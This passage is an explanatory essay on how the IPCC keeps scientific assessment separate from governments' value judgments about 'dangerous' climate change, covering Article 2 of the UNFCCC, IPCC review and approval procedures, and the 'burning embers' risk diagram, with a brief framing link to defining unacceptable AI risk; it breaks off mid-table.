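# How the IPCC separates evidence from value judgment about "dangerous" climate change, and what that offers for defining unacceptable AI risk

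## What does the climate convention ask governments to prevent, and what is the IPCC's part?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses scientific knowledge about climate change for governments. Its reports inform negotiations under the 1992 climate convention, the treaty in which nearly every country agreed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate. How much warming counts as dangerous depends partly on evidence, such as evidence about heatwaves or crop yields, and partly on what people value and how much risk they are willing to accept. Over about three decades, the IPCC has developed ways to supply the evidence while leaving the judgment to governments. Governments now face a comparable problem with artificial intelligence (AI), because they have to decide which of its risks are unacceptable while experts still disagree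 about how large those risks are.

### The text of Article 2

Article 2 of the *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (UNFCCC) sets the treaty's objective, which is to stabilise greenhouse gas concentrations in the atmosphere at a level that prevents "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system" (United Nations, 1992). "Anthropogenic" means caused by humans. The parties (the governments that have joined) should reach that level soon enough that ecosystems can adapt naturally, food production is not threatened, and economic development can continue sustainably. The treaty is dated 9 May 1992 and came into force on 21 March 1994.

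Article 2 limits the concentration of greenhouse gases in the air. It does not specify a temperature or a level of emissions. A 2004 concept paper by Anand Patwardhan, Stephen Schneider and Serguei Semenov describes the steps that lead from emissions to danger. The IPCC's secretariat later attached the paper to a briefing for delegates (IPCC, 2009). Emissions raise the concentration, which changes the climate by an amount that scientists know only within a range. The changed climate affects people and ecosystems, and somebody has to judge which of those effects are dangerous.

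The convention does not define "dangerous", though Article 1 defines nine other terms, including "emissions" and "greenhouse gases". (It also defines "climate change", but only as change that human activity causes by altering the atmosphere. The IPCC's *Annex I*, the glossary to its 2023 synthesis report, applies the phrase to natural change as well.) Article 2 does not name anyone to decide what counts as dangerous. It mentions the Conference of the Parties, the regular meeting of the governments that have joined, only as the body that may adopt further legal instruments with the same objective.

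The conditions on timing leave much of the question open. Whether a changing climate threatens food production depends on how well farmers adapt as well as on the weather, and Article 2 doesn't specify whose food production matters or how large a loss counts as a threat. The word "sustainable" is even vaguer. Patwardhan, Schneider and Semenov noted a long dispute over whether to sustain particular species and resources or the general capacity to produce, which allows one resource to replace another. The IPCC secretariat observed in 2009 that the debate over what is dangerous and how much time is sufficient had continued since the convention came into force.

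### How the IPCC works

The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988, before the convention existed. That December, the UN General Assembly asked it to assess the size, timing and likely effects of climate change, along with realistic ways to respond, according to the climate news site Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the panel's current disputes. The panel has 195 member governments, according to Tandon and McSweeney (2024), *IPCC meeting in Sofia fails to agree timeline for seventh assessment report*.

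The panel does no research of its own. Scientists at universities and institutes run the climate models, take the measurements and publish the results, and IPCC authors then judge what the published work shows as a whole. The IPCC (2013) procedures describe the essence of a lead author's task as "synthesis of material drawn from available literature". If few researchers have studied an outcome, the authors therefore have little to assess, even if governments want to know about it.

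Three working groups divide the subject. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II covers impacts, adaptation and vulnerability, and Working Group III covers mitigation, which means cutting emissions or removing greenhouse gases from the air. Much of what bears on the word "dangerous" falls to Working Group II. A synthesis report then draws the work of all three together. Carbon Brief's record of publication dates gives this sequence:

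| Assessment report | Working group reports | Synthesis report |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1990 | 1990 |
| Second | 1995 | 1995 |
| Third | 2001 | 2001 |
| Fourth | 2007 | 2007 |
| Fifth | 2013–2014 | 2014 |
| Sixth | 2021–2022 | 2023 |
| Seventh | no dates agreed | planned for 2029 |

The IPCC's 1990 report came out before the convention existed, and its 1995 report was the first to give Article 2 specific attention. The 2001 synthesis report opens with Article 2 and the question of what scientific, technical and socio-economic analysis can contribute to determining what is dangerous. Its answer is that such analysis can supply evidence for decisions that are value judgments.

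Governments take part in a report from the beginning. A scoping meeting drafts an outline, and the member governments, meeting as the panel, must agree to it. Governments and observer organisations then nominate experts. The working group's elected bureau chooses authors from the nominees and may add others, aiming for a range of scientific views and regions, a balance of men and women, and a mix of new and experienced authors. Outside experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks, and then governments and experts review a second draft for at least eight weeks. The procedures require authors to clearly identify competing views that have significant scientific support. After the report is finished, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies. Work on the Seventh Assessment has begun. EnviroNews Nigeria's *IPCC authors meet for Second Lead Author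 Meeting of Working Group I* gives 10 August to 2 October 2026 as the period for expert review of the first Working Group I draft.

Under IPCC procedures, governments endorse the finished text in one of three ways, depending on the part. They "accept" the chapters, which means they consider the text comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not gone through it line by line. The cover must carry a notice that they have not approved it in detail. They "approve" the Summary for Policymakers, the short text at the front, by discussing and agreeing on every line. For the longer part of a synthesis report, they use an intermediate procedure and "adopt" the text section by section, roughly a page or less at a time.

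Approving a summary signifies that it is consistent with the chapters, and the session is supposed to consult the leading chapter authors to check this. After governments have accepted the chapters, authors may still change them where necessary to make them consistent with the summary, and must list those changes in writing.

The argument for this laborious procedure is that a government cannot easily disown a sentence that its own delegates agreed to. The drawback is that delegates can delay, soften or remove a sentence they dislike. Governments also have influence at earlier stages, which the scholarly chapter *politics of approval* traces from the election of the bureau and the outline through the nomination of authors and the review rounds. According to the chapter, delegates often receive the final draft of a summary only a day, and sometimes only an hour, before the approval session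 opens.

Governments also control the timetable, and they have been unable to agree on one for the Seventh Assessment. Many want all three working group reports in 2028, in time for the second "global stocktake", the five-yearly review of progress under the 2015 Paris Agreement. Others, with India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the most vocal, argue that developing countries need longer to prepare and review the drafts. In October, four schedules were still under consideration, with the last of the three reports due between September 2028 and July 2029 (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*). On 4 December 2026, governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but postponed the timetable decision to a meeting in Singapore in March (Carbon Brief, 2026, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*). Robert Vautard, who co-chairs Working Group I,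 said the panel could continue its work, but "under very difficult conditions".

### Risk, confidence and temperature

IPCC authors use "risk" in a particular sense, which they fully standardised only in the most recent round of reports. *The concept of risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Reisinger, Howden and colleagues, 2020), a guidance note for IPCC authors, explains risk as "the potential for adverse consequences for human or ecological systems". "Potential" means that the consequences are uncertain, whether or not anyone can quantify the uncertainty. If a bad consequence is certain, IPCC authors are to call it a trade-off instead. The full definition also notes that people hold diverse values and objectives, so the same consequence may be adverse for some and not for others.

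Climate risk arises from the interaction of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. A hazard is a climate event or trend that could do harm. Exposure is the presence of people, property or ecosystems where the hazard could reach them. Vulnerability is their susceptibility to harm, including any lack of means to cope. Climate-ADAPT, a European website on adaptation to climate change, gives the example of drought damage to farming. The hazard is the frequency and intensity of drought, the exposure is the farmland, and the vulnerability depends on how well the crops resist drought and whether the farmers have irrigation. Two districts can face very different risks from the same drought, and a district can lower its risk by building reservoirs even as droughts get worse. This is one reason why temperature alone doesn't determine how much danger there is.

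Reisinger and colleagues therefore say that an author who knows only that floods will become more frequent should not write of "flood risk", because the phrase requires some account of what the floods would do to people or ecosystems. Even "hazard" implies possible harm, so using it requires knowing what the physical change could affect. Heavier rain may be a hazard to a town in a narrow valley but help a farmer on dry ground. Working Group I therefore uses a more neutral term, "climatic impact-driver", for a physical change whose effects may be good, bad or mixed. The definition of risk now also covers responses to climate change, since a climate policy may fail to achieve its purpose or do damage elsewhere. Risks can also combine, and the IPCC's 2022 report describes cascades, in which one event triggers another.

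IPCC authors use two sets of fixed terms to convey how sure they are. Confidence describes how well founded a finding is, and can be very low, low, medium, high or very high. It depends mainly on the strength of the evidence and how far the literature agrees. Likelihood expresses a probability, and authors use it where they can quantify one. On the IPCC's current scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. "Unlikely" means at most 33%, "very unlikely" at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. "About as likely as not" means 33% to 66%. Low likelihood is different from low confidence, though the two are easy to confuse. We can say with very high confidence that ten tosses of a fair coin are exceptionally unlikely to all come up heads. If researchers have barely studied some catastrophe, confidence in any estimate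 of it will be low, but that doesn't make the catastrophe improbable.

Confidence in a finding also depends on how authors phrase it. Reisinger and colleagues compare the statement that further warming will increase the risk to a system, such as a coral reef or a region's farms, with the statement that the risk becomes high at a particular number of degrees. Authors may have high confidence in the direction of change but only medium confidence in its size. A statement that names a temperature is more useful to a government looking for a limit, but it is harder to support because its authors must be confident that this much warming would measurably change the rainfall, heat or other conditions that drive the risk.

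Any such temperature also needs a starting point. Recent IPCC reports generally measure warming from pre-industrial times, using the 1850–1900 average as a stand-in because instruments did not cover enough of the globe before then. The best-known risk diagram in the 2001 report shows warming relative to 1990, when the world had already warmed by about 0.6 °C. Adding 0.6 °C converts its figures to the pre-industrial baseline, so 1.4 °C above 1990 is about 2 °C above pre-industrial.

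## Why does the IPCC say that science alone cannot decide what is dangerous?

The IPCC holds that scientists can estimate the effects of a given amount of warming and their likelihood, but cannot settle whether those effects are dangerous. Calling them dangerous means judging them unacceptable, and people who agree on every fact can still disagree about that. The panel needed a position because the convention does not define the word, and the negotiators did not share even an unwritten definition that the IPCC could have applied.

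### What the negotiators intended

*Article 2 of the UNFCCC*, a 2005 history by Oppenheimer and Petsonk, draws on the negotiating record and interviews with some of the participants. It traces much of Article 2 to a 1989 conference of ministers at Noordwijk in the Netherlands. The Dutch government proposed stabilising greenhouse gases at levels that would keep climate change within "tolerable limits". Most negotiators accepted this, though some also wanted an assurance that economies would not suffer. The conference's declaration contains an early version of Article 2's conditions about ecosystems, food and development.

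The phrase about preventing "dangerous" interference appears a year later, in the declaration of the Second World Climate Conference in Geneva, where the Austrian delegation had introduced the long-term objective. Austria was proud of the 1985 ozone treaty, concluded in Vienna, but that treaty set no measurable long-term limit on atmospheric concentrations. The Austrians did not want the climate treaty to repeat the mistake.

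This explains why the convention has a long-term objective, but not how its drafters wanted governments to recognise danger. They might have meant fixed environmental limits or a weighing of costs against benefits, and Oppenheimer and Petsonk conclude that "the answer is unclear". A former US negotiator told them that those who wanted a purely economic definition "lost", because the binding text of Article 2 does not require anyone to calculate costs, including the cost of adapting. Daniel Bodansky, a former State Department lawyer, reads the same text as neutral, so that governments could regard a change as benign if people can adapt to it. The drafters also put off choosing a number. The IPCC therefore had no agreed meaning of "dangerous" to use, and according to Oppenheimer and Petsonk, it considered supplying one to be outside its legal remit.

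### The position from 1995 to 2007

The IPCC took up Article 2 after a World Meteorological Organization resolution in July 1992, two months after the date of the treaty. Representatives of 116 governments approved the resulting synthesis line by line in Rome in December 1995. In it, the IPCC (1995) left it to "the policymaker" to determine which concentrations are dangerous, and described its own task as providing a sound scientific basis. The IPCC calculated the emissions that would stabilise carbon dioxide at 450, 550, 650, 750 and 1,000 parts per million, but stated that it was not recommending any level.

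Much of the IPCC's caution in 1995 came from a lack of knowledge. It wrote that it was not yet possible to link particular impacts to specific greenhouse gas concentrations, and that choosing a target was difficult "at present". A reader could reasonably expect better models to produce the answer one day.

The 2001 synthesis report gives a different kind of reason. In reply to its first question, which governments had posed, it states that decisions about dangerous interference "are value judgments determined through socio-political processes". Those processes take account of development, equity and sustainability, as well as uncertainty and risk. The report adds that the basis for the decision will vary between regions, because the effects of climate change and the capacity to cope with them also vary, and that no single measure, such as money, captures all the relevant risks. Better models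 would not remove either difficulty. Yet according to a later account by the IPCC secretariat, the report also noted, under its ninth question, an essential lack of knowledge about what dangerous interference is. That suggests researchers could discover what is dangerous, which is in tension with the answer to the first question.

The IPCC's *UNFCCC Article 2* (2007), a section of the Working Group II report, divides the interpretation of the article into two tasks. Scientists assess which impacts might follow from different concentrations or amounts of climate change. Policymakers then make a "normative evaluation", judging which of those impacts, at which likelihoods, are significant enough to be dangerous, individually or in combination. The Conference of the Parties is ultimately responsible for interpreting the article, and its interpretation may change as knowledge, social values or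 political priorities change. Working Group III's *What is dangerous interference with the climate system?* (2007) likewise says that science can only partially support a definition, because an interpretation is likely to rest on ethical, cultural, political and legal judgments too.

In November 2003, the panel's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, turned this position into a rule of conduct in a speech in Vienna, where governments were about to settle the outline of the 2007 report. In *Speech by Dr Rajendra K. Pachauri* (Pachauri, 2003), he warned that no part of the report should stray into "policy prescriptive territory", and used Article 2 as his example. He said scientists should confine themselves to the key vulnerabilities, the nature and extent of the impacts, and the risk of those impacts under a range of possible futures, while others determined what was dangerous.

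He said that some people might feel that the damage already done to coral reefs had crossed the danger threshold. Others, he said, might conclude that even the disappearance of small island states was not dangerous, because their whole populations could move elsewhere. A month later, Pachauri (2003), in *Address to the Ninth Conference of the Parties*, told the convention's governments that the IPCC "cannot itself possibly make the value judgment".

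### From evidence to judgment

These texts mostly assert the conclusion, but the argument behind it is easy to reconstruct. In 1995, the IPCC reported estimates of how much land would be lost if the sea rose one metre and coastal protection stayed as it was: 0.05% in Uruguay, 1% in Egypt, 6% in the Netherlands, 17.5% in Bangladesh and about 80% on Majuro Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Even if all these figures were correct, someone who cares about the total area lost might find the outcome tolerable, since Majuro is tiny, while someone who believes that no people should lose their homeland would find it intolerable. They disagree about whose losses count and for how much, and more accurate estimates would not settle that.

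Judging whether a given amount of warming is dangerous also requires comparing different kinds of losses, such as reefs with harvests, deaths with money, and losses now with losses later. The IPCC described a dispute of this sort in 2007. The Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change, concluded that governments should keep greenhouse gas concentrations below the equivalent of 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide and that delay would be costly. Earlier economic analyses, including William Nordhaus's, had supported a slow increase in efforts to cut emissions. The economist Partha Dasgupta argued that the difference arose from how the review treated fairness between generations. If he was right, the two sides could agree on all the physics and still recommend different policies.

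Governments must also decide how much chance of a bad outcome is too much. In an example from their 2004 concept paper, Patwardhan, Schneider and Semenov put the warming at which the Greenland ice sheet would lose its stability at about 3 °C. Because the models behind that figure are uncertain, they use a hypothetical curve to show the probability of crossing the threshold at each temperature. Below about 1 °C, the ice sheet has a better than 90% chance of staying stable, so a government that wants to be 90% sure of keeping it must hold warming to 1 °C. Above about 5 °C, the ice sheet has a better than 90% chance of losing its stability, so a government that will act only when it is 90% sure of losing it can wait until 5 °C. Research can narrow the gap between the two temperatures, but it can't determine which one a government should use.

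The argument is sound but easy to overstate, because a statement can depend on a value judgment that hardly anyone disputes. A doctor who calls a dose of arsenic dangerous, for example, is assuming that death is bad. Patwardhan, Schneider and Semenov concede something similar about the climate. They distinguish limits that a society chooses as damage rises smoothly from thresholds in the climate system itself, such as the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet. They expect that virtually all policymakers would find crossing such thresholds unacceptable because of the scale and irreversibility of the changes. For those outcomes, most of the remaining disagreement is about how likely they are and how much risk of them to accept.

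Governments also wrote some values into the convention. Besides setting the conditions in Article 2, they defined the "adverse effects" of climate change in Article 1 as significant harmful effects on ecosystems, social and economic systems, or human health and welfare. This definition helps assessors decide which impacts to look at, but not which are large enough to be significant.

### Izrael's search for a safe limit

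The most direct challenge to this position came from Yuri Izrael, a Russian scientist and vice-chair of the IPCC, who wanted the panel to prepare a technical paper on the greenhouse gas concentrations that would prevent dangerous interference. In January 2003 he chaired a meeting of about thirty experts in Geneva to discuss the idea, and the IPCC's *Proposal for a Technical Paper on Levels of Greenhouse Gases* (2003) includes the meeting's report. Izrael argued that the question of safe limits had a substantial scientific component as well as a political one, and that the main obstacle was lack of knowledge. Drawing on a method from his 1983 book, he proposed calling a level dangerous if exceeding it would make changes in the climate system or in ecosystems irreversible.

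His colleague Serguei Semenov, who would co-write the concept paper the following year, showed what a result might look like. His sample calculation gave this condition:

ΔCO₂/300 + ΔCH₄/10 + ΔN₂O/1.5 ≤ 1

Each Δ is the long-term addition to the present concentration of a gas (carbon dioxide, methane or nitrous oxide) in parts per million. If only carbon dioxide increased, it could rise by 300 parts per million. A rise of 150 would use half of the allowance and leave the rest for the other two gases. Any combination that satisfies the condition keeps warming within 3 °C, which Semenov took from the 2001 report as the critical threshold for the Greenland ice sheet.

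The formula is useful because it turns a limit on warming into limits on greenhouse gases, which is what Article 2 asks for. But someone has to decide that Greenland's ice should be protected before doing the calculation. Semenov's steps include finding the thresholds whose crossing "is considered unacceptable", but Semenov doesn't specify by whom. Izrael's criterion has the same gap. Whether a change is irreversible is a scientific question, but whether irreversible changes are the dangerous ones is a value judgment. Under this criterion, the extinction of an obscure beetle would be dangerous, but a famine from which the fields recover would not.

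Several participants objected in Geneva. Hans-Martin Füssel, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, said that specifying dangerous climate change was ultimately a value judgment and that the draft did not deal adequately with this. Jean-Pascal van Ypersele, a Belgian climate scientist, pointed out that Izrael had left out the second half of Article 2, with its conditions on ecosystems, food and development. Haroon Kheshgi of ExxonMobil questioned the science, saying that estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide spanned a factor of three, so any temperature limit corresponded to a broad range of concentrations.

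Martin Parry, who co-chaired Working Group II, suggested that the IPCC get round the problem by breaking "dangerous" down into elements that scientists can assess, such as whether a change is reversible and whether it happens smoothly or in jumps. The IPCC would then set out the findings by sector, region and period, and policymakers could work out which levels mattered to them. The meeting put four options to the panel, including a technical paper, a full special report and covering the subject in the next assessment. In February the panel made Article 2 one of seven themes running through the 2007 report.

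Izrael lost the argument about where the limit comes from, but he was right that much of the work is scientific. Semenov himself moved towards the panel's position. In the 2004 concept paper, he and his co-authors treat most of the steps between emissions and danger as science, but write that value judgments often play an essential part in one step, setting critical thresholds for human well-being.

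### Does the argument require scientists to stay silent?

Other scientists named a dangerous level without waiting for governments. In 2006, James Hansen of NASA and his colleagues wrote that warming of more than 1 °C above the 2000 level "will constitute" dangerous climate change, based on the likely effects on sea level and species extinction. The IPCC quoted the passage the next year. According to Oppenheimer and Petsonk, a group of leading US ecologists had told President Clinton in 1997 that warming of more than one degree over the coming century could be dangerous to vulnerable ecosystems.

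The ecologists' claim is easier to defend as science. Warming is dangerous *to* an ecosystem if it is likely to destroy it, and researchers can test that. Hansen's verdict covers the climate as a whole, so it also depends on the premise that rising seas and extinctions on this scale are unacceptable. He and his colleagues named the effects they had in mind, so readers who weigh those effects differently can reject the conclusion and still accept the evidence. The IPCC's argument is compatible with scientists giving such verdicts, but because evidence alone is not enough to support one, they have a reason to disclose the rest of their reasoning. Scientists can also avoid giving a verdict by speaking conditionally, for example by stating how much warming is compatible with a 90% chance of keeping the Greenland ice sheet.

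The IPCC's own restraint therefore needs a separate justification, and Pachauri gave one in Vienna when he called that restraint central to the panel's scientific credibility and effectiveness. The panel speaks for a very large body of experts, and readers could easily mistake its values for its findings. The experts would not have agreed on a number either. The abstract of *Article 2 of the UNFCCC* gives limits ranging from 1 to 4 °C, and from 450 to 700 parts per million of carbon dioxide equivalent, depending on the example of dangerous change. A drawback of restraint is that people may take the absence of a verdict to mean that the experts see no danger.

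Pachauri soon broke his own rule. The Institute for Public Accuracy, a US advocacy group, reported him as saying that the world had "already reached the level of dangerous concentrations" of carbon dioxide. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, demanded his resignation in *Pachauri Must Resign as Head of UN Climate Panel* (2005), citing his work as scientific adviser on a report by campaigning organisations. It complained that a policy advocate could not be relied on for unbiased analysis. The institute was hardly neutral, but he had left himself open to that complaint with his 2003 speech.

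### Danger as people experience it

Izrael and Hansen disagreed with the IPCC about how far scientists could go, but both would have had experts define danger. Dessai, Adger and colleagues (2004) objected to this in *Defining and experiencing dangerous climate change*. They described the existing definitions as competing, somewhat arbitrary and generally the work of "experts" (their quotation marks). They distinguished "external" definitions, based on expert analysis of physical and social systems, from "internal" ones, based on people's own experience or perception of being unsafe. They argued that sound policy has to take account of both.

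In Pachauri's island example, an outside assessor might record a successful relocation as a modest loss, since everyone survives and has a house. The islanders may experience it as the end of their country, and an assessment that omits this is missing part of the harm.

Perception is a poor guide to probability, though. People can fear something very unlikely or fail to notice an ice sheet slowly becoming unstable, and those who would suffer most from its collapse may not be born yet. Internal definitions are better evidence of what people value than of how likely a harm is. Social scientists can collect that evidence with surveys and interviews, so the second of the IPCC's two tasks is also open to research. But a survey can't determine whose view should prevail when communities disagree.

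The negotiators of Article 2 had little evidence of this kind. Oppenheimer and Petsonk found that the negotiators paid most attention to physical and biological vulnerabilities, less to economics, and almost none to ethical and cultural considerations. Developing countries do not appear to have been active in discussing the article. They were more concerned with how countries would share the burden of cutting emissions.

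## How is the IPCC's coloured risk diagram, the "burning embers", made?

In 2001 the IPCC sorted the harms of climate change into five categories, which it called reasons for concern, and drew a diagram showing how the risk in each category grows as the world warms. Each category has a column beside a temperature scale. The column is white at the bottom and turns yellow and then red higher up, and since 2014 it can also turn purple. The scientists who drew the first version nicknamed it the "burning embers". They meant it to help readers decide for themselves how much warming is dangerous. The colours therefore show levels of risk, and no line marks where danger starts.

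### The five reasons for concern

The authors of the 2001 chapter began with three groups of evidence and added two more in later drafts, according to Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues (2020), in *Burning Embers*, a history of the method by scientists who had themselves worked on IPCC reports. As O’Neill, Oppenheimer and colleagues explained in *IPCC Reasons for Concern regarding climate change risks* (2017), the five categories are these:

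- Unique and threatened systems are ecosystems and ways of life that depend on a particular climate in a small area. Coral reefs are the usual example, along with tropical glaciers and some indigenous communities.
- Extreme weather events include heatwaves, heavy rain, drought and coastal flooding, together with the harm they do to people, property and ecosystems.
- The distribution of impacts covers harm that falls mainly on particular places or groups. Climate change has already reduced wheat yields in South Asia, for example, while some crop yields in South America have risen.
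- Global aggregate impacts are totals for the whole world in one unit, such as money lost, lives affected or species at risk of extinction.
- Large-scale singular events are abrupt and sometimes irreversible changes, often called tipping points, such as the disintegration of the Greenland ice sheet.

Distribution has its own column because a worldwide total can look modest while a few countries lose heavily. The categories also overlap. Coral reefs influence three of the five columns because they are a threatened ecosystem, suffer damage from spells of extreme heat, and could collapse suddenly. O'Neill and colleagues consider this an imbalance that more research could correct.

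### Drawing the first diagram

In 1990 and 1991, Frank Rijsberman, Rob Swart and Pier Vellinga had already published charts that showed warming and sea-level rise as traffic lights, with solid blocks of green, amber and red (though they appeared in print as greys). Amber began at 1 °C above pre-industrial temperatures and red at 2 °C. The researchers openly used the charts to propose targets. *The Colour of Risk* (Mahony and Hulme, 2012) quotes Vellinga and Swart as writing that the goal must be "to go for the green light" and to keep warming well below 2 °C.

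Early versions of the IPCC diagram also ran from green to red. *Epistemic geographies of climate change*, a doctoral thesis by Mahony (2013), draws on interviews with thirteen of the scientists involved. Mahony found that they replaced green with white because many people took green to mean "no risk". One author also thought green looked worse. Yellow stood for low risks, or for harm to some systems, and red for greater or more widespread harm.

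For a time, the column for aggregate impacts had some blue at the bottom to show benefits, because several economic studies, some by an economist on the team, projected net gains from the first degree or two of warming. William Nordhaus, however, had found losses from the start of warming. After an argument, the team removed the blue on the grounds that the studies disagreed. The finished scale had no colour for benefits, so small gains, small losses and no effect were all shown in white.

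It was harder to decide where each column should change colour. The team had no formula and instead read the existing studies, argued about them in meetings and settled on positions by consensus, without keeping a systematic record. They had a few data points for some parts of the diagram and none for others. One scientist told Mahony that it was like putting a picture out of focus until only shades remain.

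They also blended the colours deliberately. An environmental economist on the team called the chart "skilfully blurred", because the authors did not want it to look like an on-off switch and could not say that 1.9 degrees was good and 2.1 bad. Blurring is an honest way to show that a threshold is uncertain, but it doesn't show why. A wide band of orange could mean that the studies conflict, that there are hardly any, or that the authors disagreed about how bad the effects would be.

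A second economist recalled that the team argued until everybody was exhausted, and that the diagram ended up "a bit more red than we actually had agreed on". The economist said they let it stand because they thought nobody would take it seriously, and called that a big mistake. The economist was speaking from memory about a decade later, and other interviewees considered the positions extremely conservative. Without a record of the discussions, it is hard to tell who was right.

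### Four levels of risk

The IPCC updated its five assessments in the text of its 2007 report but left out the diagram. It restored the diagram in 2014 with firmer definitions and a fourth level. The scale now runs from undetectable (white) through moderate (yellow) and high (red) to very high (purple). A risk transition is the range of warming over which a column passes from one level to the next, and each of the three transitions has its own test.

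Risk becomes moderate when scientists have at least medium confidence that harm of the relevant kind is detectable and that climate change contributed to it. It becomes high when the impacts become severe and widespread. It becomes very high when it is high on all the IPCC's criteria for a "key" risk, and in particular when people or ecosystems have limited ability to adapt.

Scientists can apply the test for moderate risk without deciding how much the harm matters, because the test concerns what they have observed and what caused it. The test for high risk depends partly on a value judgment about what counts as "severe". The test for very high risk also mixes fact and value. Biology determines whether a coral can survive in hotter water, but whether a village that could protect itself only by moving has "adapted" depends on what its people count as a loss.

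Under these definitions, white can also cover real harm that is hard to trace to climate change. In 2014 the aggregate column was still white at the temperatures of the time, because researchers had not yet detected a worldwide effect on lives, money or species and traced it to climate change with enough confidence. When IPCC authors drew a separate ember for sea-level rise, they could not apply the usual test to coastal damage, because most of the observed increase in damage came from growth in population and property, and data on past coastal defences were missing. They instead relied on evidence attributing the sea-level rise itself to climate change.

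Authors now also rate their confidence in the position of each transition. It is easier to be confident of a wide range than a narrow one, so the rating and the width of the range depend on each other. In *Key Risks across Sectors and Regions*, a chapter of the 2022 report, O'Neill, van Aalst and colleagues put the transition to high risk from extreme weather at 1.0 to 1.5 °C with high confidence. They added that the upper end would fall to 1.3 °C if medium confidence were enough.

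### One column, step by step

The 2014 column for unique and threatened systems is a useful example because its authors later explained their reasons. They had judged the risks in round numbers above the average temperature of 1986–2005, which was about 0.6 °C above the pre-industrial level. Measured from the pre-industrial level, their 2 °C becomes 2.6 °C, which looks more exact than they intended.

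They placed the transition to moderate risk below the 1986–2005 temperature, which means the world had already passed it. Their evidence was observed damage. Arctic sea ice had declined, permafrost in Alaska had thawed, glaciers had shrunk on every continent, and corals had bleached and died in hot water.

They put the transition to very high risk at about 2.6 °C. One set of projections for thousands of species found that between 15% and 37% faced an increasing risk of extinction at 2.1–2.3 °C. Other studies projected that the Succulent Karoo, a region of rare desert plants in South Africa, would lose 80% of its area. Many climate models projected that the Arctic Ocean would become nearly free of summer ice somewhere between 1.6 and 2.6 °C. One study found that only 6% of reefs would avoid long-term degradation at 2 °C, even on optimistic assumptions about how well corals adapt. Much of this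 evidence concerns warming below 2.6 °C, so stricter authors could have used it to support a lower figure.

The remaining transition, from moderate to high risk, was placed at about 1.1–1.6 °C. O'Neill and colleagues write that "in broad terms" this is halfway between the other two, to reflect the way risk generally increases over the range. This is consistent with the numbers, since the midpoint between 2.6 °C and a value below 0.6 °C is below 1.6 °C. Some projections also supported the choice. At about 1.6 °C, the Arctic would lose more than two million square kilometres of sea ice, or 30% of its recent extent. At 1.5–2 °C, about 95% of reefs would suffer long-term degradation unless corals came to tolerate more heat. But none of these findings shows that severe and widespread harm begins at 1.1 °C, so the authors filled that gap by interpolation.

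Evidence therefore supplies a list of effects and the temperatures at which they are likely to occur, and the authors use judgment to turn that list into colours. Some of their judgments are about facts, such as how fast corals can adapt or what happens between two temperatures that researchers have studied, and later research can show that these are wrong. Other judgments are about importance. The authors had to treat the loss of most reefs as "severe", and to use a single colour for reefs, desert plants and the culture of Inuit communities that live off the sea ice. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that some authors value the existence of species more highly than others do, and may therefore see the risks in this column as more serious.

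In the column for extreme weather, a single choice involved both kinds of judgment. The IPCC put high risk at about 1.6 °C because average projected warming stays below that level until about 2035. It chose 2035 because 25–30% of days would by then be as hot as the hottest tenth of days in 1961–1990, which is a large change, and because projections to that date depend little on future emissions. O'Neill and colleagues call this choice "somewhat subjective", since few studies had projected the effects of the extra heat.

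This complicates the division of labour that the IPCC described in 2007, in which scientists assess impacts and policymakers evaluate them, because calling an impact severe is already an evaluation. The authors do not call it unacceptable, however, and a government can agree that a risk is red and still choose to take it.

### Eliciting judgments in rounds

Until 2014, chapter authors agreed on the transitions through ordinary discussion. For the 2019 special report on land, eight authors from different chapters, regions and disciplines instead used expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting and reconciling the judgments of several experts. Medical researchers often use it when there is too little evidence to guide treatment. Zommers and colleagues describe the steps.

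The eight experts first reviewed more than 300 articles and recorded the evidence in a shared database. They then agreed on what each level of risk meant. A risk counted as moderate, for instance, if it was likely to harm fewer than a million people, or between 50 and 300 million hectares of land.

In the first round, each expert gave a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate for the temperature of every transition, with reasons. The organisers removed the names, plotted the estimates and sent them back to the group. In the second round, the experts could revise their answers, and those whose estimates were far from the others typically went back to the literature. The third round was a discussion, in which a facilitator made sure that the group properly considered differing views, and which continued until the group agreed on each transition. For the stability of food supplies, the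 estimates for moderate and very high risk drew closer together between the first two rounds, while those for high risk barely changed.

This procedure addresses what went wrong in 2001. Anonymity makes it harder for a forceful colleague to sway the group, and outsiders can check the written reasons. The procedure offers less protection against a mistake that all eight experts share, which is a real possibility because they worked from the same database. It also doesn't remove value judgments. The experts decided among themselves how many people must suffer before a risk stops being moderate, and that is a judgment about how much harm matters.

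Another 2019 report, on the oceans and frozen regions, used a points system. It scored factors such as flooding, erosion and building density for several kinds of coast, subtracted points for protective measures, and converted totals between 0 and 75 into colours. Readers can follow each step, but somebody still has to decide how many points make a coast red. Zommers and colleagues concede that the link between scores and risk needs further validation. For the 2022 report, the IPCC used expert elicitation to update all five reasons for concern.

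The diagram's scale measures climate change by temperature alone, a weakness that better procedures cannot fix. In 2017, O'Neill and colleagues compared projections of hunger and found that the total number of people at risk depended much more on how societies develop than on how much the world warms. Two futures with the same temperature can therefore deserve different colours. In the land report, the IPCC responded by drawing separate embers for different paths of social and economic development.

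### Did new evidence move the transitions?

The table gives the warming above pre-industrial temperatures, in °C, at which each column reaches each risk level. The 2014 figures follow the 2017 review, which slightly revised the range for high risk from singular events. The 2022 report put present warming at about 1.1 °C.

| Reason for concern | Moderate | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique and threatened systems | 2014: below 0.6 | 2014: 1.1–1.6; 2022: under way at 1.1 | 2014: about 2.6; 2022: 1.2–2.0 |
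| Extreme weather events | 2014: about 0.6 | 2014: about 1.6; 2022: 1.0–1.5 | 2014: not assessed; 2022: 1.8–2.5 |
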